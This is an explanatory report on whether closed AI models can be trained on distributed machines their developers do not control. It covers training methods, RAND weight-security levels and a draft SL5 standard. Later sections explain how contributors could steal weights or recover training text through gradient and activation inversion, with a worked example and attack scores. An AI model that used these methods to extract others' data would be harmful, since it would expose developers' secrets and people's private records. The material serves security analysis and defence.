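# Whether closed frontier models could be trained on distributed computers their developers do not control

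## How a model is trained on machines with many owners

Distributed training over the internet means training a single AI model on machines in different places, often with different owners, that exchange data over ordinary network connections instead of a data centre's special cabling. Start-ups and research groups took it up because very few organisations can afford a data centre of the size that frontier models (the most capable of their time) need, while plenty of usable chips sit in universities, small firms and people's homes. Several of the largest models trained this way are free for anyone to download. The developer of a closed model, by contrast, wants to keep the trained model secret, and a stranger whose machine helps to train it may be able to copy whatever passes through that machine. Whether such a network could produce a closed model depends first on what each machine has to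 hold and send during training.

### One training step

A language model is a long series of matrix multiplications arranged in layers. The entries of those matrices are its weights, and anyone who copies them has the model. Large models have tens or hundreds of billions of weights; "70B" means 70 billion.

Training usually begins with random weights and repeats one step a very large number of times. The machine takes a batch of text, runs it through the layers, and compares the model's guess for each next token (a word or a piece of one) with the token that really came next. The average error is the loss. The machine then works backwards through the layers and computes, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight moved a little. The resulting list of numbers, one per weight, is the gradient. Finally every weight moves a short way in the direction that lowers the loss:

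new weight = old weight − (learning rate × gradient)

The learning rate is a small number that the developer chooses. AdamW, the update rule most language-model developers use, also keeps two running averages for each weight, so a machine training the model stores about three times as many numbers as the model has weights. The gradient is about as large as the model itself.

### Three ways to divide the work

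No single chip can hold a frontier model during training or finish training it in a reasonable time, so developers divide the work among many chips. Meta, for example, trained Llama 3 405B on 16,384 GPUs (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026, *Agora*).

The simplest way to divide the work is data parallelism, in which every participant holds a complete copy of the model and processes a different share of each batch. Each participant computes a gradient from its share, sends it to the others, and applies the average of all the gradients, so the copies stay identical. Each gradient is as large as the model and is sent once per step.

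Tensor parallelism splits individual matrices across GPUs. Each GPU holds a slice of every layer and computes only part of that layer's output, so the GPUs must combine partial results inside each layer, many times per training step. Engineers keep this traffic inside one node (a single server, often with eight GPUs), where the links carry hundreds of gigabytes per second. None of the internet runs described below uses tensor parallelism across machines with different owners.

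Pipeline parallelism gives each machine whole layers of the model. One machine might hold layers 1 to 6 and the next layers 7 to 12. Each machine passes its output numbers, called activations, to the next, and the last machine computes the loss. Gradients for those activations travel back along the same route. The gradients for the weights can stay on the machine that computes them, although machines that hold the same layers must still synchronize occasionally. Activations cross the network for every small portion of the batch, so developers compress them heavily. Cruz's *Orion-100B*, a report from the company Macrocosmos, describes shrinking each transfer from 140.6 MB to 2.2 MB.

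Pipeline training protects the model's secrecy better than data-parallel training, because each contributor holds only one section of the model instead of all of it. However, the traffic passing through a contributor's machine may reveal more than that section, and the mathematics doesn't prevent one person from enrolling several machines, which could give them more sections.

### Training apart and averaging seldom

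A model with 70 billion weights, each stored in two bytes, takes up 140 GB, and so does one gradient at the same precision. Sending either one over a 1 gigabit per second connection takes almost 19 minutes. At 60 megabits per second, which Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives as a typical home upload speed, it takes more than five hours.

Now compare that with the length of a step. In the run that Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, report, each participant had eight of Nvidia's B200 GPUs and got through 30 steps of a 72B model in 20 minutes, or 40 seconds a step. A participant like that, exchanging a full gradient after every step over a 1 gigabit line, would compute for 40 seconds and then wait 19 minutes. Its GPUs would stand idle about 97% of the time. If it exchanged once every 500 steps, it would compute for five and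 a half hours and then wait the same 19 minutes, a loss of about 5%. (Averaging really moves about twice the volume over each line, which doesn't rescue the first case or ruin the second.)

So the arithmetic favours rare exchanges. Whether the model still learns properly is a separate matter, and Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, tested it at Google DeepMind. Their method, whose name stands for "distributed low-communication" training, goes like this:

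1. Every site starts from the same weights, θ.
2. Each site trains alone on its own share of the data for H steps, typically several hundred, and ends up with its own weights, θᵢ.
3. Each site computes how far it has moved, θ − θᵢ, and sends only that difference.
4. The differences are averaged, and a second update rule applies the average to θ. All sites start the next round from the result.

The averaged difference serves as a gradient, but it sums up hundreds of steps. With eight sites, a model of 150 million weights and H = 500, the researchers got a perplexity of 15.02 (a measure of how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better). Ordinary data parallelism with the same data and compute got 15.30. Lengthening the interval from 50 steps to 1,000 raised perplexity by only 2.9%. However, these models were tiny, with at most 400 million weights, and the method loses quality as more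 sites take part. By Epoch AI's reading of a later study, going from one site to eight lowers quality about as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. A naive extrapolation suggests that 10,000 sites would need six times the compute for the same result.

Developers can also shrink the updates that participants send each other. Lidin and colleagues had participants exchange updates every 30 steps. Each participant sent only the 64 largest numbers out of every 4,096, rounded to two bits, and saved the remainder for later rounds. This made the updates more than 146 times smaller. An exchange took 70 seconds on average, and the GPUs were busy about 94.5% of the time.

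In the original DiLoCo, every site waits for the slowest one. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that removes this wait. The method splits the model into 24 fragments. At each step, the sites send one fragment to a central synchroniser, which merges whatever versions have arrived, gives more weight to sites that have processed more text, and sends the merged fragment back. The sites keep computing in the meantime. If one fails, the others carry on, and when it returns it copies the current state from a healthy neighbour.

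At 9 billion weights, models trained this way did about as well as conventionally trained ones, averaging 68.0 against 67.8 on text benchmarks and 55.3 against 56.2 on image benchmarks. In a simulation of a 5B model spread over eight data centres, keeping the chips busy 95% of the time took 0.84 gigabits per second of bandwidth instead of 198. The team also ran a real test with a 12B model on eight groups of chips across the United States. *Decoupled DiLoCo*, DeepMind's announcement (Douillard 2026), puts the links at 2 to 5 gigabits per second and the speed at more than 20 times that of conventional synchronisation. The technical paper calls the speed comparison "somewhat contrived", because a serious conventional run would have reserved more bandwidth in advance.

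The experiment is good evidence that distance is no longer much of an obstacle, at least for models of these sizes. It gives no evidence about trust, because Google owned all the machines. Every group of chips held a complete copy of the model, which is harmless on Google's own machines but would let an outside owner copy a closed model.

### How large the open runs have become

In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet had used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, about a thousandth of the amount used for frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. The 2026 runs can be compared with these figures using a common rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token.

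| Run | Weights | Tokens | Operations (approx.) | Who took part | What each participant held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10B | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | approved participants | full copy |
| Consilience | 40B | 1.2 trillion | 3 × 10²³ | approved participants | full copy |
| Covenant-72B | 72B | 1.1 trillion | 5 × 10²³ | anyone with the hardware | full copy |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6B | 500 billion | 3 × 10²² | anyone | one of 7 stages |
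| Orion-100B | 100B | 1.1 billion | 7 × 10²⁰ | machines rented for the run | one of 16 stages |

The number of weights is a poor guide to how much training a model received. Orion-100B has the most weights of the five, but it was a two-day test of the system on 48 rented GPUs, which Macrocosmos stopped because of cost. It used roughly one seven-hundredth of Covenant-72B's compute. 0G, a company promoting a rival system called DiLoCoX, points to a 107B model from 2025, though its own comparison lists DiLoCoX as a training framework and Covenant-72B as a training run. Covenant-72B used the most compute of the finished models in the table. It scored 67.1 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6 for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B. This is respectable for about 20 participants at a time, but LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, and Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (2026) described Covenant-72B as perhaps "a bit old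 fashioned in 2026".

The gap to the frontier has probably widened since Epoch AI measured it. Internet runs had been growing about twentyfold a year and frontier runs about fivefold, and at those rates internet runs would catch up in five and a half years. But none of the 2026 runs in the table exceeded the range Epoch AI had already given. If frontier runs kept growing fivefold a year, the gap by late 2026 is several thousandfold. Epoch AI attributes the gap more to money and chips than to bandwidth. It says the techniques could probably work for much larger models, but the networks would struggle to gather enough machines, and frontier companies can afford data centres that train models more efficiently.

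Lidin and colleagues published their model's weights, including intermediate versions, under an Apache licence, and tested the model against public copies of INTELLECT-1 and Consilience. Prime Intellect, which organised INTELLECT-1, had planned to release its training data as well, according to The Decoder's *AI startup Prime Intellect trains first distributed LLM across three continents*. With Pluralis-8B, Avraham and colleagues aimed for a model that no single participant ever holds in full, so that its value stays with the contributors as a group. Of the five designs, this one comes closest to letting strangers train a model without being able to take a copy of it. However, Pluralis's own machines saved checkpoints of the stages, so the company could presumably assemble the full model.

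People have spread reinforcement learning over the internet as well as pretraining. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers to a problem, a program scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Writing the answers takes a lot of computing but little communication, so it suits machines with limited bandwidth. For INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect coordinated more than 800 nodes to train a 32B model. This approach doesn't keep the weights secret, because each node needs a recent copy of them to write answers.

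### Four kinds of compute

People use "distributed" for arrangements that have little in common when a developer wants to keep something secret. They differ in who owns the machines and what the developer knows about the owners.

A developer may spread a training run over its own sites. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across neighbouring buildings, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*. In such a run, one company controls the hardware, the staff and physical access to the sites.

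Using a contracted cloud is one step away from owning the machines. OpenAI and Anthropic have historically relied on larger technology companies to build data centres for them. The developer deals with a large firm under a detailed contract and can negotiate over who enters the building. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* puts the number of companies with enough data-centre capacity for frontier models at around a dozen.

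Other machines belong to identified outside providers, such as a university or a small hosting company with spare racks. INTELLECT-1 and Consilience admitted only participants on an approved list, and Macrocosmos rented its GPUs for Orion-100B from several providers. The developer knows whom to sue, but it may know very little about who has physical access to the servers.

The organisers of a training run see an anonymous contributor only as an account on a network. At least 70 such contributors took part in Covenant-72B over the course of the run, and its organisers could count them only by their blockchain identifiers. Pluralis-8B used 330 contributor nodes, mostly consumer GPUs, and its operator had no privileged access to any of these machines.

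Untrusted compute means machines whose owner may try to read or copy what runs on them. Machines from anonymous contributors clearly qualify, and those from identified providers often do. Whether a cloud qualifies depends on how capable a thief the developer has to keep out. The open networks have defences against bad contributions, but these don't stop participants from copying the model. In Covenant-72B, a validator tested whether a participant's update lowered the loss, and whether it helped more on the data assigned to that participant than on other data. These tests catch sabotage and participants who copy each other's work, but someone who did honest work and also kept the weights would have passed every check. This didn't matter for Covenant-72B because its weights were going to be public anyway.

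## What secrecy requires, and the argument that only models meant for release qualify

Covenant-72B's organisers could accept contributors keeping a copy of the model. A developer that wants to prevent this has to decide whom it is trying to stop, because a curious hobbyist and a foreign intelligence service require very different defences.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND (2024), an American research institute, proposed a scale for this in *Securing AI Model Weights*, drawing on interviews with about thirty security and AI experts. It ranks a developer's defences by the strongest attacker they would probably stop. The scale concerns theft of the weights, since a thief who has them needs little else: some hardware to run the model, and its architecture, which the weights themselves may give away. (RAND later built a similar scale for research know-how in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*.)

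| Level | Attackers the defences should stop | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | amateurs | 1, with limited expertise | days | $1,000 |
| SL2 | professional opportunists | 1, broadly capable | weeks | $10,000 |
| SL3 | criminal syndicates, and insiders | 10 experienced professionals | months | $1 million |
| SL4 | standard operations by leading state hackers | 100, in several professions | a year | $10 million |
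| SL5 | top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | years | $1 billion |

The budgets are a poor guide to how dangerous a contributor is, because a contributor starts with physical access to the machine and full control of its operating system. Apart from insiders, RAND's attackers up to SL3 start with no access to the developer's systems. The insider is therefore the closest match on the scale, and RAND explicitly says that SL2 doesn't cover insiders. So SL3 is the lowest level whose list of attackers includes anyone much like a contributor.

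At SL3, RAND wants the developer to keep the weights in a few centrally managed places, on machines it shares with no other organisation. At least two locked doors or staffed checkpoints should separate those machines from any public space. Even authorised researchers should not read the weights directly, but should work through software that makes copying hard, with a cap on how much output they can take away, or in a room cut off from all networks. At most 20 people should be able to copy the weights, and no third-party service should have access to them. Every contributor to Covenant-72B, by contrast, received a full copy of the weights.

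RAND describes these measures as a benchmark, not a compliance standard, so a developer may reach the same level by other means. If a contributor's hardware hid the weights from its owner, one could argue that no third party had access to them. The SL3 rules therefore exclude today's training runs over the internet, but a better-protected run might pass.

SL4 is stricter. The weights must sit in a physically separate setup, in a room with nobody else's hardware, and third parties can never enter. RAND suspects that a standard cloud service couldn't meet these conditions, though a more specialised one might. The developer must also use hardware, such as low-bandwidth cables, to limit the flow of data out of the setup, so that only a small part of the model could leave in a year. RAND suggests a limit of 5% of the weights' size, but says the right figure needs more research.

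A limit like that is hard to reconcile with distributed training, even if the developer owns every site. Each upload from a Covenant-72B participant was about 2 GB, according to the compression figures from Lidin and colleagues. RAND advises counting only four bits per weight when setting limits, because models compressed that far still work fairly well. A 72B model would then take up 36 GB, and a 5% limit would allow 1.8 GB a year. A single upload would use up that allowance, and participants made one roughly every 20 minutes. A larger model would have a larger allowance, but its updates would grow in proportion. The experts RAND consulted argued heatedly about output limits, and some thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. A developer who agreed and dropped the limit would have more room for distributed training, but would lose a defence that works when the others have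 failed.

Confidential computing enters at SL4 too. The term means running code in hardware-isolated, encrypted memory that the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was the next step for protecting weights, though in mid-2024 it wasn't ready for production. RAND attaches conditions:

- The isolated area of the chip, called a trusted execution environment, must resist physical attack. The GPU versions available in 2024 did not.
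- The key that encrypts the weights must originate inside that area and stay there.
- Only audited and signed code may run there, and it may output nothing except the model's responses.

The condition about outputs suits a finished model that answers questions. A machine in a training run also has to send out updates, so someone would have to show that those updates don't reveal what the hardware hides.

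RAND treats confidential computing as an addition to guards, private rooms and output limits, and at SL4 it wants four independent layers of defence, each able to hold if all the others fail. On a contributor's premises, the contributor controls the doors and the cables, so confidential computing would have to provide most of the protection alone.

At SL5 the developer can keep the weights on a completely isolated network. No more than 50 GB of data may leave that network per month, and several people must approve each transfer. Alternatively, the developer can keep the weights inside tamperproof devices that run and fine-tune the model but can't output its weights. RAND knew of no such device. It expected training to happen on the isolated network, and it left open whether the devices could synchronise weights with one another during training.

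In 2024 RAND wrote that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible". But RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) sets out a design for SL5 facilities that run trained models, and concludes that companies could build them today with proven technologies. They would have to accept limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. The design doesn't cover training, so a developer would still need somewhere to train the model.

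The experts agreed much less about the upper levels than the lower ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The SL4 and SL5 measures are best read as informed judgement about attackers whose methods are mostly secret.

### What developers have committed to

Anthropic has made the most detailed public commitments. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company put its ASL-3 standard, which is separate from RAND's SL3, into effect with the release of Claude Opus 4. ETO AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, a summary of an earlier version of the policy, describes the standard's target as theft by non-state attackers. Anthropic's policy history (2026) records that the company narrowed the standard in the month it took effect, excluding sophisticated insiders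 and insiders whom a state has compromised. RAND's SL3 attackers include insiders, and its example is a senior member of the research team. ASL-3 thus seems to require less protection than SL3 against insiders, the kind of attacker that a contributor most resembles.

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the company still commits to ASL-3 whatever its competitors do. Anthropic made RAND's SL4 a recommendation for the whole industry, on the grounds that a company that bore such costs alone would fall behind. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, has said that standards such as SL5 aren't currently possible. The version that took effect in July (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026) still lists the industry-wide recommendations in a separate chapter. Anthropic is also funding more speculative work,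 and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* reports that two "moonshot R&D" projects had begun by April 2026. Williams and Freund say such projects aim for unprecedented levels of security.

Estimates for the other developers are mostly informed guesses. In a talk titled *Security*, Thiergart (2025), a co-leader of an industry effort called the SL5 Task Force, put most frontier companies at the end of SL2 and on their way to SL3. A few of the most advanced might have started on parts of SL4, and some were still much lower. This was a personal estimate made a year and a half ago, and companies have had time to improve since then, but Anthropic's decision to stop promising to reach SL4 on its own suggests that the step is expensive. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 report, proposes a national programme to reach that level.

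A distributed run that reached SL3 would therefore roughly match the security Anthropic has committed to on its own, and might be more secure against insiders. Developers may face a harder test in a few years.

### The draft standard for SL5

The SL5 Task Force is a non-profit project whose participants include security staff from AI companies, data-centre operators, chip providers and people from government. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes the project's aim as a technical roadmap and standard for SL5. The task force wants companies to be able to reach that level by 2028 or 2029, and it published a first draft of the standard in March 2026 (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*). The SL5 Task Force's web copy (2026), updated in June, is still version 0.1. The draft covers only measures that take years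 to prepare, such as buildings and hardware.

It assumes the attacker in the last row of RAND's table, with about 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Its main case is a company close to automating its own AI research. Such a company would earn more from using its model internally than from selling access to it, and other states would have strong reasons to steal the model.

The draft starts with an air-gapped network, which has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. All development, training and internal use of the protected models take place there. The network may span several sites, including offices, joined by encrypted links. Each link passes through at least two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose the traffic. Every site must meet the whole standard, including the rules for shielded rooms and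 staff vetting.

Inside this network are smaller zones called weight enclaves. Any system that touches the weights directly belongs in one, whether it is training the model, running it or studying its internals. Only tested and signed code may run there. Three of the rules bear directly on distributed training:

1. Each enclave occupies a single physical facility.
2. A company may have several enclaves, but may not connect them directly by network.
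3. Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave, and anything above the limit has to travel on encrypted physical media.

The draft gives no number for the limit. Each company is supposed to set it so low that stealing the weights would take impractically long, even if nobody noticed the theft. This works only if the model is much larger than the data that legitimately has to leave, and the draft says a company needs other controls when it isn't. Distributed training often sends out too much data for this to work. An uncompressed update is as large as the model, and even Covenant-72B's heavily compressed updates would have added up to the size of the model within a day or two.

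Thiergart and colleagues write that geographically distributed training "may prove infeasible" under these rules, or may need methods substantially different from current ones. Their one example, which they call speculative, is reinforcement learning with gradients synchronised once a day by physically carrying the data between sites.

Low-communication training makes it more practical for sites to exchange disks by courier. At Covenant-72B's pace of 40 seconds a step, sites that exchanged disks once a day would train alone for about 2,160 steps between exchanges. The original DiLoCo experiments found little loss of quality with 1,000 steps between exchanges, but only with tiny models. They are weak evidence for how a frontier model would perform at twice that interval, or for how well the method would work with reinforcement learning. The couriers would also add delays.

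The rule against connecting enclaves isn't final. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether anyone can secure a long-distance link against a state attacker, even with several certified encryption devices in a row. They may relax the rule if it turns out that companies can. If not, having to move large transfers on physical media would "significantly constrain or preclude" distributed training. They ask for evidence either way, and the web copy still listed the question as open.

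All of this concerns buildings that one company controls. Google's 12B test of Decoupled DiLoCo, which kept distant sites in constant contact, would have broken the draft's rules if the model had needed SL5 protection. At that level, distance becomes an obstacle again, because of security rather than bandwidth. An outside contributor's machines could join such a network only if the contributor's premises met the full standard, which would make them a secure facility owned by someone other than the developer.

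### The argument

The draft standard applies to the most valuable models and the strongest attackers. A broader argument concludes that developers can't keep any model secret if they train it on untrusted compute. It has five premises:

1. Ordinary training needs readable weights wherever the arithmetic happens.
2. A machine's owner can read those weights unless hardware or cryptography prevents it.
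3. Hardware protection fails against someone who holds the machine.
4. Cryptographic protection costs too much.
5. If the developer vets the owners until it can trust them, the compute is no longer untrusted.

Therefore, developers can use untrusted compute only to train models they mean to release. Once a model is public, according to RAND, securing particular copies of it no longer has any value.

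Two of the premises depend on conditions they don't state. Whether hardware protection "fails" depends on who is attacking it, and whether cryptography costs "too much" depends on what the developer would otherwise pay. The argument could therefore be sound at SL5 but not at SL3, or for a frontier model but not for a small specialised one. The conclusion also assumes that a developer wants a model to be either secret or public, which leaves out models that need to be secret only for a while or only in part.

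**Readable weights.** Encryption ordinarily protects data in storage and in transit, but an ordinary chip multiplies the actual numbers, so it has to decrypt the weights first. Thiergart and colleagues say the same of AI chips, and therefore want tamper protection around the parts that do the computing. Training a useful model mostly on outside machines that never hold its weights in readable form would refute the premise. Two kinds of cryptography allow this in principle. Secure multiparty computation lets several parties compute on pieces of data that none of them can read alone, and fully homomorphic encryption allows computation on data that stays encrypted throughout. The word "ordinary" excludes both methods here, and they are discussed under cost.

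**What the owner can read.** The owner of a machine normally controls its operating system and can copy the contents of its memory. This premise may be weakest in the phrase "those weights", because a contributor in a pipeline holds only some of them. If a fragment were useless on its own, an owner would gain nothing worth stealing by reading it. RAND thought that a quarter of a model's weights might provide dangerous capabilities, and it was unsure whether 1% would be of any use. Stages in the internet runs fall between those figures, at about 6% of the model for Orion-100B, which has 16 stages, and about 14% for Pluralis-8B, which has seven. A refutation would have to show that fragments stay useless even when one person enrols many machines or several contributors pool what they have, and that the traffic passing through their machines doesn't reveal the rest.

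The argument assumes that an attacker who holds a machine can extract the weights from it, since they can open it, attach instruments and take as long as they like. In 2026, Thiergart and colleagues found that the makers of commercial AI chips still excluded physical attacks from what their products promise to withstand. The assumption would be wrong for a given security level if skilled attackers with that level's resources took chips suitable for training into their own laboratory and couldn't extract the weights. For SL3, the test would use ten professionals with $1 million, and passing it wouldn't show that the chips meet SL5. A developer could also avoid the problem with a reliable custody proof, meaning evidence of who physically holds a machine and where, by refusing to send weights to any machine that an attacker might hold.

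**The price of cryptography.** Suppose that protecting the computation multiplies its cost by *k*, and that outside compute costs a fraction *p* of what the developer pays for its own. Using the outside machines saves money only if

*k* × *p* < 1

At half the usual price, the developer could accept at most a doubling of the work. A developer that couldn't get enough chips at any price might accept more, provided the run still finished in time to be useful. The evidence against this premise would be a measured training run, on a model large enough to matter, with an overhead within those limits. A fast demonstration of encrypted inference wouldn't be enough, because training also requires computing gradients and updating the weights repeatedly.

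The premise about vetted owners is partly a matter of definition. If "untrusted" means "not yet vetted", no evidence could refute it. It becomes a factual claim if trust comes in degrees. A university may have no wish to steal a model but still employ someone who would take a bribe, and RAND counts insiders as a threat even when the developer hired them. A developer might therefore vet a provider well enough to rule out deliberate theft by the organisation, and rely on hardware to stop a dishonest technician who has an hour alone with the server. That compute would fall between fully trusted computers and a network anyone can join. If closed models could safely train on it, the argument's conclusion might still hold for anonymous contributors, but the argument would no longer show that a closed model has to stay on computers its developer controls.

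## What contributors can learn besides the weights

RAND's levels for weight security and the argument above cover only the weights. A developer may also want to keep its training data, architecture and training recipe secret. The training data may include licensed books, customers' documents or examples that the developer paid specialists to write. The architecture is the network's design: the number, kinds and sizes of its layers, and how they connect. The recipe is the developer's choices about training, such as how much of the text is code, which settings to use for the optimiser (the update rule, such as AdamW), how those settings change during the run (the schedule), and what earns a reward in reinforcement learning. Contributors can learn much of this without copying the model, and some of it even if they can't read the weights.

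### What a contributor sees directly

When nothing is encrypted, what a contributor can read in its machine's memory depends on how the developer divides the work.

| Secret | Data parallelism | Pipeline parallelism |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | the text of its own share | text at the first and last stages; activations and their gradients in between |
| Architecture | all of it | its own layers, and probably the rest by inference |
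| Recipe | optimiser settings, schedule, batch size, a sample of the data mixture | optimiser settings and schedule for its own layers, batch size |

Data parallelism lets a contributor learn much of how the model is trained. Each contributor's machine needs the whole network and the settings for every update, so its owner can log the learning rate at each step until the schedule is complete. If the developer assigns text at random, the owner also gets a representative sample of the data. For example, if a fifth of the documents are code, an owner who has seen 10,000 documents can estimate that share with a standard error of √(0.2 × 0.8 / 10,000), or 0.4 percentage points. The sample doesn't show how the developer filtered the raw text or which methods it tried and rejected.

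In a pipeline, the first stage takes the text as input, and the last stage needs the same text, shifted by one token, to compute the loss. The stages between them don't need the text, so a developer could run the first and last stages itself and give strangers only the middle ones. That would have meant running two of Orion-100B's 16 stages, or two of Pluralis-8B's seven. Contributors would still learn about the architecture, because each one sees the layers it holds. *Stealing Training Data from Large Language Models in Decentralized Training* (Dai, Lu and Zhou, 2025) assumes that such a contributor can work out the rest of the design. This is reasonable, since most language models repeat one or two kinds of layer many times.

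The reward design is easier to keep private. In reinforcement learning, the nodes that generate answers must receive the problems, but the developer can keep the scoring program on its own computers.

### Recovering text from gradients

Contributors can directly read any text on their own machines, so attacks that recover text matter when it is stored elsewhere. For instance, the developer might keep customers' documents on its own machines and let contributors see only the resulting updates.

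Most of the research comes from federated learning, in which participants such as hospitals keep their records locally and send model updates to a central server. This research usually treats the server as the attacker. However, *On the (In)security of Peer-to-Peer Decentralized Machine Learning* (Pasquini, Raynal and Troncoso, 2022) showed that when participants send updates directly to each other, any of them can attack its neighbours as a server could. The experiments used image classifiers, so the measured results don't carry over to language models, but the finding about who can see what does.

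The main attack is gradient inversion. The attacker knows the weights and has a gradient that someone else computed from a secret batch B*. The attacker then looks for a batch B that would have produced the same gradient. *Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation* (2026) puts this as a minimisation problem:

choose B to minimise D(∇L(B), ∇L(B*))

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss and D is a distance measure. The attacker starts with a random batch, computes its gradient, and keeps adjusting the batch until the two gradients match.

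With one linear layer and one input, the attacker doesn't even have to search. The layer computes y = Wx + b, where x is the input, W the weights and b a list of added constants called biases. Write δᵢ for the change in the loss when output yᵢ moves a little. Since yᵢ is the sum of Wᵢⱼxⱼ over all j, plus bᵢ, the chain rule gives

∂L/∂Wᵢⱼ = δᵢxⱼ  and  ∂L/∂bᵢ = δᵢ

An attacker can recover a single input x to a linear layer from the gradients of the layer's weights and biases. If δ₁ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the layer's first output, the first row of the weight gradient has entries δ₁xⱼ and the first bias gradient is δ₁. For example, if the input is (2, −1, 3) and δ₁ is 0.5, the first row of the weight gradient is (1, −0.5, 1.5) and the first bias gradient is 0.5. Dividing the row by 0.5 gives the exact input. Many language models have no biases in these layers, so the attacker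 learns x only up to a scaling factor. That is usually enough to recover text, because the attacker can compare the direction of x with the model's embeddings, the fixed vectors that represent each token.

A real batch contains many tokens, each a separate input to the layer. The gradient adds up their contributions, so simple division returns a blend of the inputs. But each part of the gradient is a weighted sum of those inputs. As long as there are fewer tokens than the layer is wide, the gradient spans a limited region of the space of possible vectors, one that includes the true inputs and excludes almost all wrong vectors.

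*DAGER* (Petrov, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack based on this. The attack tests whether each vocabulary token's embedding lies in the region, then uses the second layer's gradient to put the tokens that pass in order. On LLaMA-2 7B, with batches of 128 short sentences, the recovered text scored 98 to 99.7 out of 100 against the original on ROUGE-1, which measures how many tokens two texts share, in any order. On the much narrower GPT-2, the score for film-review sentences fell from 98 at a batch size of 32 to 2.8 at 64, as the number of tokens passed the layer's width of 768.

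This limit matters a great deal for pretraining, where batches often contain millions of tokens. LLaMA-2 7B is 4,096 numbers wide, and Meta trained it on sequences of 4,096 tokens, so a single full-length sequence would reach the limit.

Later attacks have loosened the limit. *SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) describes a method that drafts many candidate sentences, then looks for the small set whose gradients best add up to the observed one. With 16 film reviews of up to 512 tokens each, on the 6-billion-weight GPT-J, the method scored 76 on a stricter measure that takes word order into account, against 32 for DAGER. It still recovered some text at a batch size of 128, though pretraining batches are far larger.

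Low-communication training makes the attack harder still, since each update combines many training steps. Petrov and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 with 16 sentences. The participant went through them 20 times, four at a time, and sent only the total change after 80 steps. The attack still scored 96. With a higher learning rate and half as many passes, it scored 84. Li and Li also found that leakage persisted after several local steps.

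But these tests repeat a few sentences, while a DiLoCo site reads new text at every step. Even with one 4,096-token sequence per step, 500 steps would mix about two million tokens into a single update. Methods like these seem very unlikely to recover the text exactly from such an update. An attacker might instead try to find out whether a particular document was in the data, which is called membership inference. Fine-tuning is riskier because a developer may train on small batches of its most sensitive text.

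### Recovering text from activations

The owner of a pipeline stage can see each token's activations separately, rather than only a sum over the whole batch, so large batches give much less protection.

Dai and colleagues tested an attacker at the third of six stages while a developer fine-tuned a public model. The attack has four steps:

1. Download the public model that the developer started from.
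2. Run public text through its early layers and record the activations that would reach the attacker's stage.
3. Train a second model to turn those activations back into text.
4. Give it the activations that arrive during the real run.

The attack works because fine-tuning hardly changes the early layers, so activations from the public copy resemble those in the real run. With LLaMA3-8B, the recovered text scored between 80 and 96 on ROUGE-1, depending on the dataset. From a set of invented personal records, the attack exactly recovered 42% of email addresses and 16% of phone numbers. The attack nearly stopped working when the researchers built the second model from a different family than the victim's.

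The gradients sent back through the pipeline also help the attacker. In *LLM-Attack Suite*, Politis and Pappas (2026) split a small GPT-2 after its sixth layer and tried to recover 32-token passages. From activations alone, they recovered 94.2% of the tokens and 13.7% of the passages without any mistake. Using the returned gradients as well raised these figures to 97.4% and 37.8%. Adding a little noise to the gradients, or rounding them to eight bits, made almost no difference to recovery.

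All of these attackers had a public copy of the early layers. A closed model trained from scratch has no public copy, so the easiest version of the attack would not work. Someone who held the early layers could still use a method like the one in *What Does the Server See?* (2026), which adjusts a guessed input until its activations match the observed ones. The paper cites a proof that different inputs to a language model almost always produce different activations, so the activations normally contain enough information to identify the text.

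A contributor could get those layers by enrolling several machines. With one machine at the first stage and another in the middle, they could also collect pairs of text and activations, and use them to read text that entered through someone else's first stage. If the developer runs the first stage itself, contributors can't see the text directly, and both methods are blocked as long as the developer keeps that stage's weights private.

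Compressing activations only partly protects the text they encode. Politis and Pappas shrank each activation from 768 numbers to between 64 and 256. An attacker who knew how the compression worked still recovered between 19% and 69% of tokens on average, depending on where the model was split. Orion-100B's transfers shrank about 64-fold, compared with at most 12-fold in this test, so its activations may reveal less, but measuring how much less would require a separate test.

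### Adding noise

A developer can also add random noise to updates before anyone else sees them, which may spoil an attacker's calculations without disturbing learning much. *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) measured the effects of noise on both learning and attacks, using Gemma-3-4B. Its attack has the same structure as DAGER but replaces the yes-or-no test for each token with a gradual search, which tolerates errors better. DAGER's score fell to zero at every noise level tested, while TIGER's fell more slowly. The table gives ROUGE-1 scores for 16-token sequences, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise.

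| Noise (σ) | 1 sequence | 8 sequences |
|---|---|---|
| none | 98.8 | 92.2 |
| 0.00001 | 97.4 | 83.9 |
| 0.0001 | 94.1 | 27.8 |
| 0.001 | 71.1 | 19.4 |

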